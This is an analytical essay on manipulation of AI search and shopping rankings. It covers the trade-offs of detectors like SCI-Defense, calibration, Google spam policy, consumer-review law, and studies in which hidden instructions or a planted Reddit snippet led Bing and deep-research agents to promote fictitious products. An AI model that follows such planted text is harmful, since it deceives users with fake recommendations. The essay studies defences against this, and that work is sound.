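Researchers label the same edit differently. Before computing any results, Yu and colleagues sorted nine rewriting methods into five that "fabricate or inflate" and four that only change style. The first group included adding quotations, citations and statistics. Nimase and colleagues call those three methods "white-hat", the search industry's word for legitimate. Li and colleagues define an attack as the malicious use of an optimization method, but in their test they count every optimized page as an attack. SCI-Defense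 flagged 70% of the listings with added quotations, which is 70% recall under Yu and colleagues' labels but a 70% false positive rate if the edits are legitimate.

Nestaas and colleagues asked in 2024 whether manipulating a model's preferences is necessarily "black-hat", or illegitimate. A hidden instruction clearly is, but some other tactics that work on a model, such as matching the customer's wording, are standard marketing advice. When a user asked for the best camera and the planted text used the words "the best camera to buy", the answer mentioned only the attacker's camera 36% of the time, compared with at most 9% for other wordings. The researchers concluded that it is unclear where the boundary should be.

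### Four places to draw the line

Suppose two sellers of the same Gates hose publish the same review, word for word. One runs a garage and wore out the hoses she describes, while the other had a language model invent the story.

A ban on false claims separates these two sellers correctly. It protects buyers from deception and leaves sellers free to argue as hard as they like with facts. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* proposes four similar tests, all of which an edit must pass. Facts and qualifications must remain true, and any statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. The text must contain no hidden commands to the model. The seller must disclose any commercial interest and must not invent criticisms of competitors. The garage owner passes if she can document her own tests and says that she sells the hose. The other seller fails because the review and the criticisms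 are invented.

Li and colleagues cite this survey when they write that optimization and manipulation differ in intent. The survey separates the two mostly by conduct that someone could check, such as whether a review is real. But a platform can apply only one of the survey's tests, the one for hidden commands, from the listing's text alone. A ban on false claims also permits a true but one-sided listing that pushes a better product down the ranking.

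A broader test is whether the seller intended to influence the ranker. It would cover tricks that nobody has listed yet, and it explains why hidden text is objectionable even when the text is true. But it gives strange results for the hose reviews. The garage owner would be guilty if she wrote her review with AI search in mind, while the other seller would be innocent if he had never heard of AI search and only wanted to fool shoppers. A narrower version would prohibit only text that a seller wrote for the model and did not mean shoppers to read. That rules out tiny white letters but permits both hose reviews.

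A third approach is to consider only the effect, meaning whether the product ranks higher than it deserves. This describes the harm most directly, since the buyer gets a worse hose and a better seller loses a place, whatever anyone intended. But the two reviews are identical and promote the same hose, so they have the same effect. By this test, neither seller has manipulated the ranking if the hose is the best of the ten, even though one of them lied, and both have if it is the worst, including the garage owner. The approach therefore suits an audit of the ranker better than an accusation against a seller, and even an audit needs some measure of merit.

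Finally, a platform can publish a rule, such as a ban on criticizing named rivals in product descriptions. Sellers know the rule in advance, and a reviewer can apply it by reading the text, without establishing anyone's honesty or motives. Both hose reviews break it, and both sellers can comply by deleting a few sentences. But shoppers lose the garage owner's genuine test results, and a platform that sells its own products could write rules that suit itself.

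The four lines justify different responses. If a listing breaks a published rule, it is reasonable to ask the seller to edit it, but the violation doesn't show that the seller is dishonest. Accusing the seller of dishonesty requires evidence that a claim is false, which a detector of persuasive writing doesn't provide.

### How many flags are right

Even with an agreed definition, a good detector can make more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose a site has one million listings, 1% of them manipulated, and its detector matches SCI-Defense's results on the CORE attacks, with an average recall of 92.9% and a false positive rate of 1.2%. The detector would catch 9,290 of the 10,000 manipulated listings but also flag 11,880 of the 990,000 honest ones, so only 44% of its flags would be right.

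In general, if a share p of listings is manipulated,

share of flags that are right = p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR].

| Share of listings manipulated | Manipulated listings flagged | Honest listings flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 929 | 11,988 | 7% |
| 1% | 9,290 | 11,880 | 44% |
| 10% | 92,900 | 10,800 | 90% |

Half of the flags are right when about 1.3% of listings are manipulated. As manipulation becomes more common, each flag is more likely to be right, but the number of wrongly flagged listings hardly falls. If 10% of listings were manipulated, a platform could defend automatic demotion much more easily, but it would still demote 10,800 honest listings.

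These figures favor the detector because they assume that every manipulator writes like CORE. SCI-Defense caught only 0.8% of manipulations that used long lists of buyers and situations. If half of manipulators used such lists instead, and 1% of listings were manipulated, it would catch about 4,700 listings, and 28% of its flags would be right.

Changing the threshold doesn't easily solve the problem. Lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 raises average recall to about 96.8% and FPR to 2.5%. On the example site, that catches another 385 manipulated listings but flags another 12,870 honest ones, or 33 honest listings for each extra manipulated one. Raising the threshold to 0.60 cuts recall to 46% for reasoning attacks and 42% for reviews.

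A flag still multiplies the odds that a listing is manipulated by 0.929 / 0.012, or about 77, so flagged listings are a sensible place to look. But if 1% of listings are manipulated, moving every flagged listing to the bottom would penalize more honest listings than dishonest ones. Many of those honest listings would have ranked low anyway, but the loss could be serious for a seller who depended on a high ranking.

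Human review can reduce the damage, but it takes time. If each of the 21,170 flags took five minutes to check, the work would take about 1,760 hours, close to a full-time year for one person. The reviewers would also need evidence from outside the listing, such as purchase records and account histories. If they had that evidence and correctly judged 90% of the manipulated listings and 90% of the honest ones, the platform would demote 8,361 manipulated listings and 1,188 honest ones. The 90% is an assumption, and reaching it might take more than five minutes per flag.

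SCI-Defense records a reason for each flag so that sellers can appeal, but an appeal is more useful against some charges than others. A seller accused of criticizing named rivals can delete the criticism, while one accused of inventing tests has to produce records, which a small garage may never have kept.

False flags probably won't be spread evenly across honest sellers. A seller tends to write all of its listings in a similar style, so a few honest sellers may receive many flags while most receive none. If each listing instead had an independent 1.2% chance of a false flag, an honest seller with 200 listings would have a 91% chance of receiving at least one. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* warns that a strict filter may penalize small publishers who legitimately describe their own products, while a lenient one favours whoever can produce the most content. It recommends measuring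 a defence's effects on competition and source variety as well as its false positives.

### A threshold from one catalogue can fail on another

The calculation above assumes that the FPR stays at 1.2%, but the rate can change a lot when a platform applies a detector to different listings. Nimase and colleagues set their judge's threshold to flag 5% of original descriptions and tried three ways of choosing it. One pooled all the descriptions, another gave the five datasets equal weight, and the third chose the threshold on four datasets and applied it to the fifth.

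| Dataset | Descriptions | Flagged: pooled | Flagged: equal weight | Flagged: threshold from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragroll | 399 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| STSData | 30 | 36.7% | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| RewriteToRank | 200 | 10.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| LLM Rank Optimizer | 40 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C-SEO Bench sample | 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the five | | 10.8% | 4.8% | 10.4% |

The last column is the closest to a platform buying a detector that someone else calibrated. The results there look acceptable on four datasets but disastrous on STSData. If 1% of a catalogue were manipulated and the detector caught all of it, a false positive rate of 43% would mean that only about 2% of the flagged items were actually manipulated.

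STSData contains only 30 products, so the 43% is imprecise. Treating the descriptions as independent gives a 95% range of roughly 27% to 61%, which is still far above the intended 5%. Pooling also failed because Ragroll supplies more than half of the descriptions and the judge rates them as unusually innocent. A marketplace could have the same problem if its largest category determined the threshold for all the others.

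An incorrect FPR also makes it difficult to tell how much manipulation there is. A platform can estimate this from the share of all listings that the detector flags:

p = (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

In the one-million-listing example, the detector flags 2.117% of listings. With an FPR of 1.2%, the formula gives the correct share of manipulated listings, 1%. If the FPR were really 2%, the same number of flags would mean that only 0.13% of listings were manipulated, and about 94% of the flags would be wrong. The platform couldn't distinguish these two situations by the flag count alone.

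When a platform calibrates the detector on its own listings, some of those listings are already manipulated. Suppose that 10% are, and that the platform sets the threshold to flag the most suspicious 1%. Even if every flag were right, the detector would catch only a tenth of the manipulated listings. The platform therefore needs to calibrate on a sample of listings that people have checked, ideally from each category. It also needs to check the calibration again whenever the judge or its prompt changes.

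### What Google and consumer law forbid

Google's spam policies now cover AI answers. They define spam as "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems" into featuring content prominently, and give attempts to manipulate generative AI responses as an example. The earlier definition covered only content designed to deceive users or to manipulate Google's systems in order to rank highly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) dates the change to May 2026 and quotes Google's explanation that it wanted to clarify that the policies apply to all of Google Search.

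The definition depends on purpose, since an attempt counts even if it fails. Most of the practices Google lists are easier to see than purpose. Hidden text includes white text on a white background, so the category covers the camera page from Nestaas and colleagues' experiment. Keyword stuffing includes blocks of text that name cities and regions to rank for them, which resembles listing every possible vehicle. Google can also act against practices it hasn't listed. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

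The invented hose review could fall under Google's ban on attracting users under false pretenses. But the same policies describe good affiliate pages (pages that earn money by linking to a shop) as having original reviews, rigorous testing and product comparisons. The garage owner's review has all of these, and the invented one imitates them.

Google's site reputation policy covers outside content placed on an established site mainly to exploit that site's ranking. Google promises to notify affected sites and let them fix the problem or appeal, and eligible sites can then take the dispute to mediation. Human reviewers consider design, quality, authorship and whether the content also appears elsewhere, and no single factor decides the case.

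The penalty for that practice depends on where the user is. Outside the European Economic Area, Google may take manual action against the pages. Inside it, Google may instead treat the pages as separate from the host site and rank them on their own merits. A marketplace could similarly rank a flagged listing on its price, rating and specifications instead of moving it to the bottom. A wrongly flagged seller would then lose only the benefit of the wording. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would do little to discourage repeated attempts.

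Consumer law bans some manipulation directly. A US Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since October 2024, prohibits businesses from creating or buying reviews and testimonials by people who don't exist or never used the product, including AI-written ones. European Union law also bans submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews to promote a product. The hose review with the invented narrator would probably break both rules. The garage owner's review would not be fake, because it describes her real experience.

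Under these rules, an authority would have to prove that the reviewer or the experience was invented, but not that the review changed an AI ranking. The rules don't cover manipulation that doesn't pose as a customer's experience, such as a step-by-step analysis, a confident tone or a long list of uses. General laws against misleading advertising may cover invented test results, but they are unlikely to cover a true, well-arranged description.

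### Promotional text on other people's pages

Rules are easier to apply to a seller's own listing than to promotional text on the open web, which may sit on someone else's page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) used 176 questions on 11 topics to study AI agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses that three open systems retrieved were on sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The same few pages kept appearing, and one agent found the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

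The researchers then tested the effect of one added sentence. To avoid changing the live web, they altered the search results on their way to the agent. In one example, they invented a restaurant called Sol Azteca and added a 12-word recommendation of it to the search snippet (the short extract shown with a result) for a Reddit page about food in Austin. In its report, the agent called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited Reddit. Across topics, 38–51% of reports mentioned the promoted name when the agent received a single altered snippet, and 30–53% did when it received a whole Reddit thread in which the added text made up at most 4%.

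Demoting a website is a poor response to this attack because it punishes the wrong people. The page belongs to a forum full of honest advice, whose owner may not know about the added sentence. Blocking user-written sites altogether stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Simple checks for unusual inputs and outputs did not reliably find the planted text. Commercial GEO companies have the same advantage because, as Tang and colleagues point out, they can publish on platforms that AI search already trusts and don't need their own sites.

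Much of the enforcement therefore falls to moderators. After publicity about an early version of the study, a forum on medical supplements realized it was a target and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the risk with 460 questions about supplements. One altered page led agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

Punishing the business that benefits is also risky, because someone else may have written the text. Nestaas and colleagues showed that a hidden instruction on an unrelated page could make Bing cite only one fictitious newspaper. It worked at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of those successes, Bing didn't mention the page with the instruction. The newspaper could plausibly deny involvement. The researchers also note that, in ordinary search, an attacker could promote a competitor with banned techniques, hoping the search engine will punish it. If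 a platform penalized every restaurant that a suspicious comment praised, a rival could get Sol Azteca demoted by praising it.

### When every seller optimizes

Honest sellers also lose when their rivals optimize and they don't. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens as more sellers optimize, using more than 1,900 queries about products and general questions, and only methods they considered legitimate. For each query, they applied the same method to between one and all ten of the documents, then measured how many places earlier the model cited the optimized documents on average.

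The gains were small even for a single adopter. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject had a statistically significant benefit. The largest came from adding a summary for AI readers to retail listings, which raised them 0.36 places, compared with 2.77 places for moving a retail listing to the top of the model's input. None of the methods helped significantly with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both models date from 2024, and the study didn't include fake reviews or other deceptive methods.

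For the methods that worked, the average gain shrank as more documents adopted them and approached zero when every document did. This is partly because the places of ten ranked products always add up to 55, so the average change must be zero when all ten have optimized. Individual sellers can still rise or fall, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether the final order suits buyers better. If every seller adds a clear and accurate summary, the average rank stays the same, but shoppers may be better informed.

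Deceptive methods can harm the user as well as the sellers. In Nestaas and colleagues' tests with several attackers, Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend any product.

A platform can discourage this without catching every manipulated listing. *E-GEO* (2025) tested a short clause in the ranking prompt that flagged questionable content. Overt manipulation became costly, and an automatic optimizer tended to move towards non-manipulative prose. Real sellers may respond differently, but their incentives are similar. Suppose that manipulation gains a seller G more places than honest editing does, and that a flag costs L places. Manipulation then stops paying when

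(recall − FPR) × L > G.

False accusations weaken deterrence because an honest seller who is likely to be punished anyway has less reason to stay honest. If a flag lowers a listing by nine places, SCI-Defense's results on CORE attacks give an expected extra penalty for manipulation of 0.917 × 9, or about 8.3 places, which is enough to deter a seller who hopes to gain six. For listings that claim to suit every buyer and situation, recall was 0.8% and the false positive rate was 1.2%. The expected extra penalty is then slightly negative, so a harsher penalty would not deter those sellers, but it would push wrongly flagged honest sellers further down the rankings.
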